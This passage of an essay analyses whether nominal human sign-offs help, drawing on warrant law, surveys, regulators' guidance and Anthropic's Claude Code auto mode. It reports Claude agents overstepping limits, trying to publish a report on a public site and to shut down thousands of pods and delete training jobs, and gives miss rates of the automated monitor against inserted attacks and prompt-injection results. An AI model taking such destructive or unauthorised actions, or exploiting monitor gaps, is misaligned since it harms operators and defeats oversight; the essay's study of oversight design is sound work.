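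The U.S. Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the evidence anyway, because the officers had reasonably relied on the judge's approval. This rule is called the good-faith exception. The Court reasoned that punishing officers for a judge's error can't deter them from breaking the law.

A judge's signature on a warrant can change the outcome of a trial without having protected anyone. A court will normally exclude what officers find when they search a home on weak grounds without a warrant, but it may well admit the same evidence if a judge first signed a warrant on those grounds. An officer who waits for a lenient judge, as some in Utah do, gets some legal protection for the evidence as well as permission to search.

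The exception doesn't cover officers who mislead the judge with statements they know are false, so a lie like the one about Breonna Taylor's packages would not qualify. It also doesn't apply when a judge has wholly abandoned the judicial role, and the U.S. Supreme Court said that a judge must not serve "merely as a rubber stamp". Whether this second limit covers an empty sign-off depends largely on what the officer could tell. A legal treatise, in the section *When the Exclusionary Rule Does Not Apply*, gives the example of a judge who signs without reading while the officer is in the room. An officer who applies electronically can't see whether the judge is reading, although an approval in under a minute is a strong hint. Officers can therefore more easily say they relied on an empty review when it is harder to detect.

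A recent case shows how far the protection can extend. In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police obtained a geofence warrant from a magistrate, requiring Google to provide location data for phones near the scene, and the data led them to Okello Chatrie. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the trial court found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. The law firm ZwillGen explains that one reason was the unsettled law on geofence warrants, so the magistrate's signature was not the only thing that excused the officers. There is also no sign that the magistrate failed to read the application. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that obtaining such data is a search. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has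 reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) reports that the Court sent the case back to an appeals court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable.

Defenders of the exception can reply that it gives police a reason to go to a judge. Officers who do so have to swear to their grounds, which leaves a record, and they risk a refusal. If courts excluded evidence whenever a judge made a mistake, some officers might look for ways to search without a warrant. The reply has some force, but it supports protecting officers who couldn't have known about the mistake, not a system in which judges routinely approve applications they haven't read. A court that examines one warrant at a time is unlikely to notice such a pattern.

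### Does a nominal reviewer make people more trusting?

Experiments can test part of Green's argument by telling only some people that a person oversees an algorithm. Waldman and Martin did this with government decisions in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022). Each of 294 Americans read 30 short descriptions of a computer program that decided which potholes to fix, how to fund schools, where to send police patrols, who received health services or who got parole. Each description gave an error rate between 10% and 50%. In some, the organisation hired a professional to oversee the decision. In others, it notified citizens that a program was deciding, and in the rest it did neither. Participants rated how legitimate each decision was from −100 to 100. Another 305 people rated similar decisions made by humans.

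| Who decides | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Program, with a professional overseeing | 8.94 |
| Program, with notice to citizens | −3.86 |
| Humans only | −8.72 |
| Program, with neither oversight nor notice | −26.39 |

A single sentence about a professional therefore made the program seem more legitimate than human decision-makers. After the researchers accounted for the other details, oversight raised ratings by 11 points compared with notice, about as much as cutting the error rate by ten percentage points. The gain was 19 points for parole and 17 for police patrols, where mistakes matter most, but 2 points for potholes, which was not statistically significant.

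This fits Green's account well, but the descriptions didn't say that the professional was ineffective. Participants may have assumed that the professional would correct the stated errors, which would make a higher rating reasonable. The study shows that mentioning oversight reassures people, but not that they would stay reassured if they knew how little the overseer caught.

The same researchers got a different result for companies. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) asked about programs that chose online advertisements, suggested songs, removed videos, hired staff or paid insurance claims. Four of their surveys compared a professional overseer with notice alone. The overseer lowered ratings by about 6 points in one survey and made no significant difference in the other three. A right of appeal raised the average rating from about −4 to 18 when the outcome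 was bad for the person affected. Perhaps people believe that a company's overseer works for the company, whereas they can use an appeal themselves, but the surveys did not test this.

Other studies are also divided. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about a city that used an algorithm to find illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a human working with the algorithm was more capable and better-intentioned than the algorithm alone, but the paper also cites two earlier studies that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and automation with a human supervisor.

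The evidence on acceptance is therefore thin and mixed, and consists of opinions about hypothetical cases. None of these experiments measured whether a nominal reviewer led anyone to take a real risk, buy a worse system or drop another safeguard. The closest behavioural evidence is the laboratory study in which a weakly enforced reporting system increased misconduct, but that study didn't involve a sign-off. The calculations above show that a little extra risk-taking would cancel out the benefit of a weak check, but nobody has shown how much extra risk-taking actually occurs.

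### Humanwashing

Even without good measurements, it is easy to see why an organisation would exaggerate what its reviewers do. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) defines its title word as using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make an AI system look safe without disclosing what the human does or whether it helps. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. The paper cites a review of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

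Some laws encourage the practice. The GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation that puts a person at the end of the process can argue that the restriction doesn't apply. Wilson and colleagues saw a similar incentive in a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. Britain's data protection regulator has said, in guidance quoted by Green, that a decision doesn't escape the GDPR rule "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it", but an organisation can still hope that nobody checks. *Humanwashing* identifies the incentive but doesn't estimate how many organisations act on it.

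In policing, the promise of a human reviewer can take the place of safety testing that nobody does. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) compares purpose-built AI, such as face-matching software, with general-purpose models that can summarise a witness statement or sort incoming reports. Developers of face-matching software have to define a correct match and measure errors to build it, so some safety testing is part of development. A police force can put a general-purpose model to a new use by writing a prompt, which makes testing optional, and guidance often relies on an officer to review the output instead.

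To find out whether a summary omits something important, that officer has to read the original statement, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Relins and Birks call this kind of oversight "incoherent" because a force can't have both the full time saving and a full review. Their claim is too strong for some tasks, since an officer can check a quotation or a date much faster than they could write the summary. But it's right about omissions, and a missing detail can be the most dangerous error in a police file.

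Rules that require careful review only for "high-stakes" uses may also give false comfort. A summary of a minor incident looks like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may later use it to decide whether a child is in danger and assume that whoever approved it compared it with the original.

American governments face a similar problem as they write rules for their own use of AI. States including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are introducing inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and human review, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). Spatola, a social psychologist, welcomes these measures but warns that policymakers may mistake a person's presence for judgement, which would reduce oversight to "procedural theater". In his research, people relied more over time on systems that simply gave them answers, and were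 worse at spotting even obvious mistakes when the system later made them.

If that is typical, false assurance tends to grow after a system's launch, because reviewers become less alert while the description of the checkpoint, and so the protection people expect, stays the same. An agency that tests its reviewers only once, when they are fresh, will overestimate their catch rate. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated use.

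### Would an honest label solve the problem?

A defender of sign-offs can reply that false assurance depends on what people are told. An organisation could describe its checkpoint accurately by saying, "A named employee approved this action. In our tests, employees stopped about one dangerous action in seven." Nobody who understood this description would treat the approval as proof of safety, and the organisation would still have the delay, the record and the named signer.

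*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) is the best available test of this reply. In the study, 1,598 Americans rated the fairness of procedures for ordering police searches, admitting pupils to schools and placing refugees, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each participant read about only one way of making the decisions.

| What participants read | Average fairness |
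|---|---|
| A person always does a full analysis alongside the algorithm | 5.20 |
| A person decides without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| The algorithm usually decides the matter, and a person only sometimes does their own analysis | 4.84 |
| The algorithm decides, and nobody can override it | 4.64 |

A person who always reviewed the case raised approval by 0.56 points compared with full automation. When participants learned that the person only sometimes did so, the gain fell to 0.20. Disclosing this therefore removed almost two-thirds of the extra approval, which gives the reply some support. Some of the remaining gain was probably deserved, because the person in that version did analyse some cases and could overrule the algorithm. But participants never learned how many errors the person caught, so the study didn't test a label as blunt as "one in seven". Even full automation scored above the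 midpoint of the scale, which suggests that there was little resistance for a human reviewer to overcome.

What people are told about a decision can also matter more than who makes it. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), 4,250 people in Germany read about decisions on refugee transfers, daycare places and university admissions. They generally considered human decisions fairer than automated ones, but giving reasons specific to the case largely closed the gap. An agency that wants people to accept its decisions may therefore not need a nominal reviewer. But reasons can also mislead. Relins and Birks point out that a general-purpose model can write a convincing justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

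Honest labels face a bigger problem outside the laboratory, because the people who would write them often benefit from vagueness. An organisation that admits its reviewer only clicks "approve" may lose its argument that the GDPR restriction doesn't apply. A judge who wrote "I have not read this application" on a warrant would make it very hard for the police to claim they had relied on the warrant in good faith. Both labels would correctly reveal that no real review took place, so organisations and judges are unlikely to volunteer them. A regulator would have to require the labels, and also require organisations to plant faults regularly so that the catch rate on the label is measured rather than guessed.

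Candour can also weaken deterrence. An employee who plans to steal data might give up if they believe reviewers read everything, but go ahead after learning that reviewers stop one attempt in seven. The organisation can limit this loss by also disclosing a true but more threatening fact, such as that auditors examine a random sample of approvals every month. The delay, the record and the signer's accountability don't depend on anyone overestimating the review, so describing it accurately doesn't weaken them.

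Finally, the label has to reach whoever relies on the approval. Anthropic came close to labelling its permission prompts honestly when it published the 13.6% figure, and a manager who has read it has little excuse for treating those prompts as a strong safeguard. A customer who is told only that "an engineer approved every change" gets no such warning. The police supervisor who opens an approved summary doesn't get one either, unless the label is attached to the file.

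## Whether the same benefits can be had without a sign-off

If an organisation admits that its checkpoint stops about one dangerous action in seven, people will ask why it keeps the checkpoint at all. The inequality for checkpoints as a whole compares a process that has a sign-off with the same process without one. Critics can object that nobody has to choose between a sign-off and nothing. They can argue as follows:

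1. If reviewers catch almost nothing, a sign-off is worth having only for its other benefits.
2. Other measures provide all of those benefits. A timer can delay an action, software can log it, one owner can answer for the whole system, random audits can deter misuse, and a reporting channel can carry dissent.
3. These measures don't imply that a person reviewed the action, so they mislead people less.

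If this is right, an empty approval adds only false assurance and the cost of someone's time.

Suppose that each year a sign-off prevents 20,000 in harm by catching errors and 100,000 through its other benefits, but adds 50,000 in harm through false assurance and takes 40,000 in staff time. Its net benefit is 30,000. If substitutes would prevent 80,000 of the 100,000, add 10,000 in harm through false assurance and cost 15,000, their net benefit would be 55,000, so the organisation should switch. It should not keep the sign-off as well if that would prevent only another 40,000 in harm (20,000 from caught errors and the 20,000 that the substitutes miss), because the false assurance and staff time would still come to 90,000.

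The third premise is only partly true, because "fully logged and audited" can give people the same false reassurance as "human reviewed" when nobody opens the logs. But most of the dispute is about the second premise.

### Timers and logs

A rate limit is better than a sign-off at slowing an agent down. In the example of the agent that sends a faulty email every second, a limit of one email every ten seconds would prevent the same 90% of the damage without anyone having to click. The limit would still apply if the user approved all emails in advance.

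A timer can run out before anyone has reviewed the action. If an agent proposes a deletion at 2 a.m. and the timer lasts an hour, the deletion goes ahead at 3 a.m. while everyone is asleep. A permission prompt would hold it until morning. An organisation can mostly avoid this problem by running the timer only while the responsible staff are at work. It could also hold every irreversible action until somebody releases it, but that would be a sign-off.

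Logs can record far more than an approval click does. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, suggests in its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that each AI agent have its own identifier. Firms might then record the agent's reasoning at each decision point, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including the agent's own assessment of whether it succeeded.

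Defenders of sign-offs can reply that an automatic log does not show that a person knew anything, but neither does an empty click. Their argument does favor a sworn statement over a log. A click beneath a clear warning falls in between. It shows that someone responded to a screen containing the warning, so they can't easily claim that nobody told them, though they can still say they didn't read it. An emailed warning with a delivery receipt is only slightly weaker evidence.

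### One owner for the whole system

Britain's Senior Managers Regime holds people accountable for whole areas of a bank without requiring them to approve each decision. Someone who owns a system in this way usually has authority that the person clicking "approve" lacks. But if the system takes a million actions a year, its owner can truthfully say they never considered the one that did the harm. The owner may also never have had a set date for reviewing the system.

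A required sign-off makes someone take a position at a definite moment. This is a stronger argument for sign-offs than the one about logs, and the space shuttle launches support it. Bryan O'Connor and Chris Scolese already had doubts about Discovery's foam, but the approval form required them to concur or object in writing before the launch. If they had only been responsible for safety and engineering, with no form to sign, the launch date could have passed without either of them recording a position.

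The moment has to be rare, though. Someone who approves 100 actions a day signs about 25,000 times a year, and few of those signatures will make them stop and think. The reply therefore supports requiring a signature when a company launches a system or gives it access to something new, such as customers' money, but gives little support to requiring one for each action.

A scheduled review could also provide a definite moment, but a busy owner can keep postponing it if the system keeps running without it. If the system has to stop until the owner answers, the company has brought back the sign-off, though perhaps four times a year instead of 100 times a day.

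### Audits, reporting channels and conscience

The evidence that random audits deter misconduct is stronger than the evidence that empty sign-offs do. But an audit can't block an act before it happens. An employee who plans to empty an account and leave the country won't worry much about an audit next month. An empty sign-off probably wouldn't stop that employee either, unless it required a second person who might refuse.

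Sign-offs also give auditors something to examine. A log could have shown when police searched Breonna Taylor's home, but the false claim was in the sworn affidavit for the warrant. Auditing warrants would be much less useful if officers didn't have to state their grounds, so audits and sworn sign-offs work better together than either does alone.

Any employee can use a reporting channel at any time, including those who would never be asked to sign off, and a report can concern a whole system instead of one item. The main disadvantage of having only a reporting channel is that the process continues if everyone stays silent, whereas a checkpoint stops it until someone signs off.

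Suppose ten engineers know about a fault, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it without being asked. The chance that at least one reports it is 40%. If the company instead requires two of them to sign off, and each has a 40% chance of objecting when asked directly, the chance of at least one objection is 64%. These numbers are invented, but they show how asking two people could be more likely to bring a fault to light than waiting for ten to volunteer.

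The third reply is that a machine substitute doesn't add another person's conscience. People don't always refuse more reliably than machines, but a leader can reconfigure an automated check far more easily than change the values of several officials. A human refusal can also persuade others because the person gives something up, as Elliot Richardson did when he resigned. A model loses nothing by refusing, and people outside the organization may never learn that it refused.

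But the reply helps only if the signer can tell what the action is for and is not the person who wants it done. In many approvals of AI agents' work, the signer is that person.

### Green's institutional oversight

Green would move the main check from individual decisions to the adoption of the algorithm. The proposal, called institutional oversight, has two stages.

In the first, the agency writes a report justifying the algorithm. The agency must rule out uses so unjust that no improvement in accuracy would make them acceptable, which in Green's view include facial recognition by police. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far the evidence supports trusting the algorithm. That evidence includes rigorous tests on the task itself and openness about the code and training data. The more harm errors could do, the stronger the evidence must be.

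| | Algorithm not trustworthy | Algorithm trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision needs much discretion | People decide alone | People decide alone, unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions |
| Decision needs little discretion | People decide alone, unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions | The algorithm mostly decides, perhaps with light supervision |

If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it also has to provide evidence that this oversight works. In the second stage, it publishes the report, and it can't use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

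Green's example of Austria's public employment service shows what the written report would change. The service uses an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers receive. It praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when people raised concerns, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. Under Green's proposal, the service would need evidence for both claims.

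Examining a sample of cases before adopting an algorithm may take no more staff time than signing off on every case afterwards. A city whose staff spend one minute on each of 10,000 cases a year uses about 167 hours. In the same time, a team could examine 500 cases for 20 minutes each, which is enough to measure an error rate of 5% to within about two percentage points. The city would learn much more about the algorithm from this review than from 10,000 hurried sign-offs.

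Green's proposal is a checkpoint too, because the agency has to wait for the public to approve an algorithm before adopting it. It keeps several benefits of a sign-off, but for the whole system. It delays adoption, leaves written claims that a journalist can test, and makes it harder for agency leaders to blame frontline staff. It does little to deter an official who misuses an approved algorithm, and it doesn't give a caseworker a chance to object to how one family is treated. An algorithm can also get worse after the public approves it, so the agency would still have to monitor it.

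Public approval could also become a formality. A city council that receives 40 long reports a year might approve them as hastily as some Utah judges approve warrants, and the false assurance would then cover every decision an approved algorithm makes. Green argues that even perfect reviewers would help legitimise an unjust algorithm by making it harder to oppose. A public vote could do the same, perhaps more effectively. But the proposal does give opponents the evidence before the agency starts using the algorithm, and it requires far fewer approvals, so each can get more attention.

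### What financial regulators want people to do

Financial regulators have reached a similar position for different reasons. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought retaining overall accountability was more important than putting a person in each loop. A speech and a draft published the following month give more of the reasoning.

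Seers (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents and that relying on a person for every action they take is "unlikely to be realistic". In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum, Breeden (2026) noted that the length of software task the latest AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. At the faster rate, tasks become eight times as long in a year. If the number of steps grows in proportion, a person who approves 50 steps per task this year would have to approve 400 next year.

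Banks had made a similar point. The Bank of England (2026) summarised three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025, at which participants said that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. These firms could still be right about the workload, even though needing fewer approvals would save them money. Breeden signalled in the speech that AI might need its own rules, after years in which the Bank had considered existing ones sufficient, so she was not arguing for lighter regulation.

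The Financial Stability Board draft distinguishes nominal, "tick-the-box" oversight from meaningful oversight, in which people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Incentive is a useful addition to the four tests of substantive review, because someone who could find a fault may still have no reason to look for it.

The draft lists several forms of oversight besides approving every decision. In one, "human-in-command", people decide how much autonomy a system gets and set its limits. In another, they intervene only when something looks wrong, such as when a customer using a chatbot becomes frustrated. The draft also lists a switch that can stop or restrict the system, and a right for customers to appeal. Machines may do most of the monitoring, but the firm and individuals "retain ultimate accountability".

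The draft gives health insurance claims as an example of decisions that might suit individual human approval. But Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial of such claims, so choosing the right kind of decision doesn't guarantee a real review. The draft suggests that firms investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations, though a high approval rate alone wouldn't prove that they were rubber-stamping.

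Overall accountability also needs a penalty behind it. The board describes its practices as a menu, not an international standard, so any penalty has to come from national law, such as Britain's Senior Managers Regime. In a country with no such law, a chart of who is responsible for which agent might create no more accountability than a perfunctory click to approve.

Not all regulators have emphasized the same thing. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority was meeting national authorities to make sure bankers adequately oversee the work AI increasingly handles, including repetitive back-office tasks.

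In its final guidance that October, the Financial Stability Board asked for more human involvement, including more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses, and told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents "do not reason like humans". This change supports the reply about conscience. A firm can give an agent an identifier and a job description, but it can't discipline the agent or expect it to resign in protest.

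In its final position, the board wants approvals where the risk is high, but not for every action. It therefore does not claim that accountability can replace every sign-off.

### Replacing the click in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of the user's approvals with an automated check. In Anthropic's test, the check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It remains unclear how many benefits beyond catching errors the old permission prompts provided.

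| Benefit | Permission prompts | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seconds for each command, or hours if the user was away | Mainly when it blocks something |
| Records | A click, with no evidence of what the user knew | No evidence of what the user knew |
| Named accountability | Little, because the user had already asked for the work | Little, for the same reason |
| Deterrence | Almost none, because users approved their own requests | Some, if the user can't easily switch it off |
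| Occasion to refuse | One for each command | One when the check returns a decision to the user |

The clearest loss is the delay while the user is away. Little else disappears, because the prompts never brought in another conscience.

Auto mode also gives users some chances to refuse an action. Anthropic says that when the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals if the agent can't make progress. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block. Users may pay more attention to a rare question about a suspicious action than to constant questions about harmless ones, although Anthropic hasn't reported a catch rate for these rare questions.

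In one incident at Anthropic, for example, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next, so the user got a single question at the point where the answer mattered.

Some blocks are stricter. Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Either step is better evidence of intent than a click on one prompt among dozens, because it takes deliberate effort. It would deter a dishonest employee only if the employer recorded the step and someone reviewed the record.

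A single check shared by many users creates a different risk, because an attacker who finds a disguise that works could reuse it against many of them until Anthropic fixes the flaw. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. These attacks were unusually hostile, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be quite different. Different people might notice different things, but there is little sign so far that this variety helps much, because Anthropic's testers caught very few of the commands that the check had missed.

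Replacing an approval with an automated check would lose much more of the benefit if the approval came from someone other than the user. Suppose an agent prepares payments for a bank employee, and a colleague has to approve each one above a certain value. An automated check might detect more faulty payments than the colleague does. But if the bank removed the colleague's approval, an employee who wanted to steal would no longer have to deceive or recruit anyone, and one fewer person might refuse or report the theft. The Financial Stability Board draft includes such dual authorisation among its suggested controls for agents that handle customers' money. The bank could use the automated check to find faults and still require the colleague's approval for the largest payments.

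## When the benefits outweigh the false assurance

A bank that requires a colleague's approval for its largest payments makes theft harder, but staff may check payments less carefully because they know somebody else will approve them. Whether the approval reduces harm overall depends on how much of the expected harm comes from theft and how much less carefully staff check. A simple model can only illustrate this trade-off, because nobody has measured all of its inputs at a real checkpoint.

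### A break-even model

Suppose that without the checkpoint, a share *w* of the expected harm comes from accidents and the rest, 1 − *w*, from deliberate misuse. Adding the checkpoint has four effects:

- The reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors that cause accidents.
- The prospect of a sign-off deters a share *d* of the misuse.
- People drop other safeguards, which raises the risk of accidents by a proportion *s*.
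- People trust the system more, so they use it more, by a proportion *a*.

Harm with the checkpoint, as a multiple of harm without it, is then

(1 + *a*)[*w*(1 − *c*)(1 + *s*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*)].

The checkpoint reduces harm if the result is below 1. The model compares whole systems because, as Crootof and colleagues argue, adding a person to fix an algorithm's weaknesses also changes how the rest of the system works.

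The table shows four cases in which the checkpoint deters 30% of misuse (*d* = 0.3). The certainty of a government audit deterred about the same share on Indonesian road projects, so 30% is a generous assumption for a sign-off.

| Misuse as a share of harm | Errors caught (*c*) | Added accident risk (*s*) | Harm ratio before any rise in use | Rise in use that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
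| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.940 | 6.4% |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.760 | 31.6% |
| 20% | 13.6% | 0 | 0.831 | 20.3% |
| 20% | 13.6% | 25% | 1.004 | None, because it already does harm |

In the top row, accidents still cause 0.8 of the original harm, and misuse causes 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 instead of 0.2. The total is 0.94, so use can rise by 1/0.94 − 1, or 6.4%, before harm returns to its original level. If misuse causes 80% of the harm instead, use can rise about five times as much with the same signature.

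The 13.6% is the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. Even that low rate triples the rise in use that the checkpoint can offset when most harm is accidental. But the benefit disappears if the organisation drops another safeguard that used to prevent one accident in five. Accidents then rise to 1/0.8 = 1.25 times their former level, so *s* is 0.25. The resulting ratio is 1.004, which means the net effect is barely harmful, but any rise in use makes it worse. Dropping the same safeguard matters much less when misuse causes 80% of the harm, since the ratio is then 0.776.

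The results also depend heavily on *d*. Brazil's lottery audits reduced later corruption by only 8%. With *d* at 0.08 and no errors caught, a 1.6% rise in use cancels the benefit if misuse accounts for 20% of the harm, and a 6.8% rise cancels it if misuse accounts for 80%. If the sign-off deters nobody and catches nothing, the ratio is at least 1 + *a*, so false assurance can only make things worse.

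### How much people relax behind another check

Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) examines why adding guards might make nuclear sites less secure. Guards may shirk because others are on duty, which corresponds to *s*, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected, which corresponds to *a*. A new guard could also be a thief, just as a second approver could join in a fraud. Bunn's *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* replies that these problems arise in virtually any system where someone decides how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

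No experiment has measured *s* for a sign-off, but some have measured how people search when someone else has already checked. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others believed a robot had inspected the boards first. The robot's marks were correct in the first three of four blocks, but in the last block it missed five defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for students working after the robot. The students working after the robot still looked over almost all of each board, so they seem to have paid less attention to what they saw.

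The students' miss rate therefore rose from 16% to 34%. That was a good trade in this experiment, because the robot found about 95% of the defects by itself. But if the first check were a sign-off that stopped only 13.6% of faults, and the second checker relaxed as much as these students did, about 29% of faults would get past both, compared with 16% if the second checker worked alone. The sign-off would have to stop more than 53% of faults to make up for the lost attention.

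People may relax less when they know the other check is poor. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier study in which people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague missed more errors, while those who followed a less reliable colleague did not. This is reassuring only if people can see the first checker's mistakes. At many sign-offs, nobody finds out what the reviewer missed, so a check that catches nothing can look perfect.

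Cymek's own experiments give a more hopeful result. People worked alone or in pairs to search images for rare targets, as radiologists do with mammograms. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent significantly less time searching, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. When the second inspectors couldn't see the marks, there was no sign that they made less effort. An organisation that wants two real reviews should therefore hide the first result from the second reviewer.

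### What the model leaves out

The ratio counts only harm, so a checkpoint that stopped everyone from using the system would get a perfect score of zero. Use also has value. Claude Code's permission prompts probably reduce use, since business customers complete more work without them. Let *V* be the annual value of a system, *H* the annual harm without the checkpoint, *R* the harm ratio and *K* the cost of running the checkpoint. If extra use is as valuable as existing use, the checkpoint is worth having if

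*aV* + (1 − *R*)*H* > *K*.

Suppose a system produces 10 million in value and 1 million in harm, and a checkpoint like the one in the table's top row costs 50,000 and raises use by 10%. Harm rises by 34,000, so the extra use must add at least 84,000 in value to cover both the harm and the cost of the checkpoint. It would add 1 million if it were worth as much as existing use, but it is probably worth much less, because many of these users would have stayed away if they had known how weak the check was. If it is worth only 5% as much, it adds 50,000, which is too little. Some of the harm may also fall on people who get none of the value.

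Delay and dissent are also missing, and both strengthen the case for the checkpoint. If people who already knew of a danger used the sign-off to prevent 2% of all harm, the rise in use needed to cancel the benefit in the top row would go up from 6.4% to 8.6%. Delay can matter much more when a faulty process repeats, as with the agent that sent an email every second, though a rate limit could have the same effect.

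Rare catastrophes are the most serious omission. Suppose that routine accidents cost 5 million a year and that deliberate misuse, which would cost 100 billion, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Misuse then makes up two-thirds of the expected harm. That share rises to 95% if the chance is 1 in 1,000 and falls to 17% if it is 1 in 100,000. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, so *w* is little more than a guess. An average also assumes that later gains can make up for a catastrophe, which isn't true if few people survive it.

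### Five conditions

The model and its omissions suggest five conditions that favour a nominal checkpoint, one where nobody expects much real review.

1. **There are few decisions.** Each sign-off takes time, and attention may fade with repetition, as it seemed to among Anthropic's testers. A rare request is also more likely to make someone stop and object.
2. **Deliberate misuse is the main threat.** If the reviewer catches no errors, the checkpoint prevents a share (1 − *w*)*d* of the harm, so doubling the share that comes from misuse doubles the benefit. The person who might misuse the system also has to be someone other than the signer.
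3. **Someone reads the records.** Otherwise *d* is likely to fall towards zero as people learn that nothing happens.
4. **The signer has power and protection.** *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers have organisational protection, as well as the expertise, time, evidence and authority that a real review requires. Protection matters most for dissent, because a signer who knows of a danger may stay silent to keep a job.
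5. **Nobody drops another safeguard in exchange.** When most harm is accidental, breaking this condition can cancel the benefit of meeting the other four.

The table applies the conditions to three checkpoints.

| Condition | Each command by a coding agent | Batches of decisions about individuals | Release of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few decisions | No | No | Yes |
| Misuse is the main threat | Usually not | Usually not | Partly |
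| Someone reads the records | Rarely | Mostly after a complaint | Probably, after a serious failure |
| Signer has power and protection | Power, but often not the facts | Often too little time to use it | Power, but protection for dissent is uncertain |
| No safeguard dropped | Only if the automated check stays | Often not | Only if independent testing continues |

### Approving an agent's commands

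Permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic. The prompts deter almost no misuse by users, because users approve their own requests. They would still be better than no check, as long as false assurance didn't raise use by more than about 16%.

But the realistic alternative to the prompts is the automated check, which caught far more of the same commands. Adding the testers' decisions to it would have stopped only 6 more commands, and a 5.5% rise in use would cancel that gain. The prompts also take far more of people's time.

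Permission prompts seem unlikely to add much protection against prompt injection when the user is tired. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that an agent will follow them. The user isn't the wrongdoer and might notice a strange command, but recent Claude models already resisted most of these attacks in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The test tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the models in auto mode. Even with permission checks off, the average success rate was only 0.09%. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks designed for the newer ones might work better.

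A prompt that appears only before a rare and irreversible action is easier to defend. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are groups of running programs. It also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A person who sees one such prompt a month has good reason to read it, especially if the screen shows how many jobs the command would destroy. An employer could also require approval from the people running those jobs, since they would know more about the damage and have no reason to hurry.

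### Signing off decisions in batches

Employers often use software to score job applicants, then ask a manager to choose who goes through to the next stage. *Meaningful human involvement*, a report by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found that most of the employers it examined believed their managers were making the decisions, but the evidence suggested that the software often was. In the regulator's example, a manager looks carefully at candidates with a "green" score but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them, so the software in effect decides who is rejected.

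This sign-off can replace a better safeguard. When software alone makes a significant decision about someone, British law requires protections that include a way to contest the decision and have a person review it. An employer that claims meaningful human involvement doesn't have to provide them. If these challenges would correct one wrongful rejection in five, avoiding them with a nominal sign-off gives an *s* of 0.25. That is the bottom row of the break-even table, where the checkpoint does slightly more harm than good even at a catch rate of 13.6%. Managers who only glance at red scores may catch fewer errors than that, and misuse is probably less than 20% of the harm, so the real result could be worse.

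The best argument for a batch signature is that it makes someone answerable for the whole group. A manager asked to sign 500 rejections can't assess each applicant but could notice that the software rejected nearly everyone over 50, and refuse to sign. If the manager did sign, a rejected applicant's lawyer would have a named person to question.

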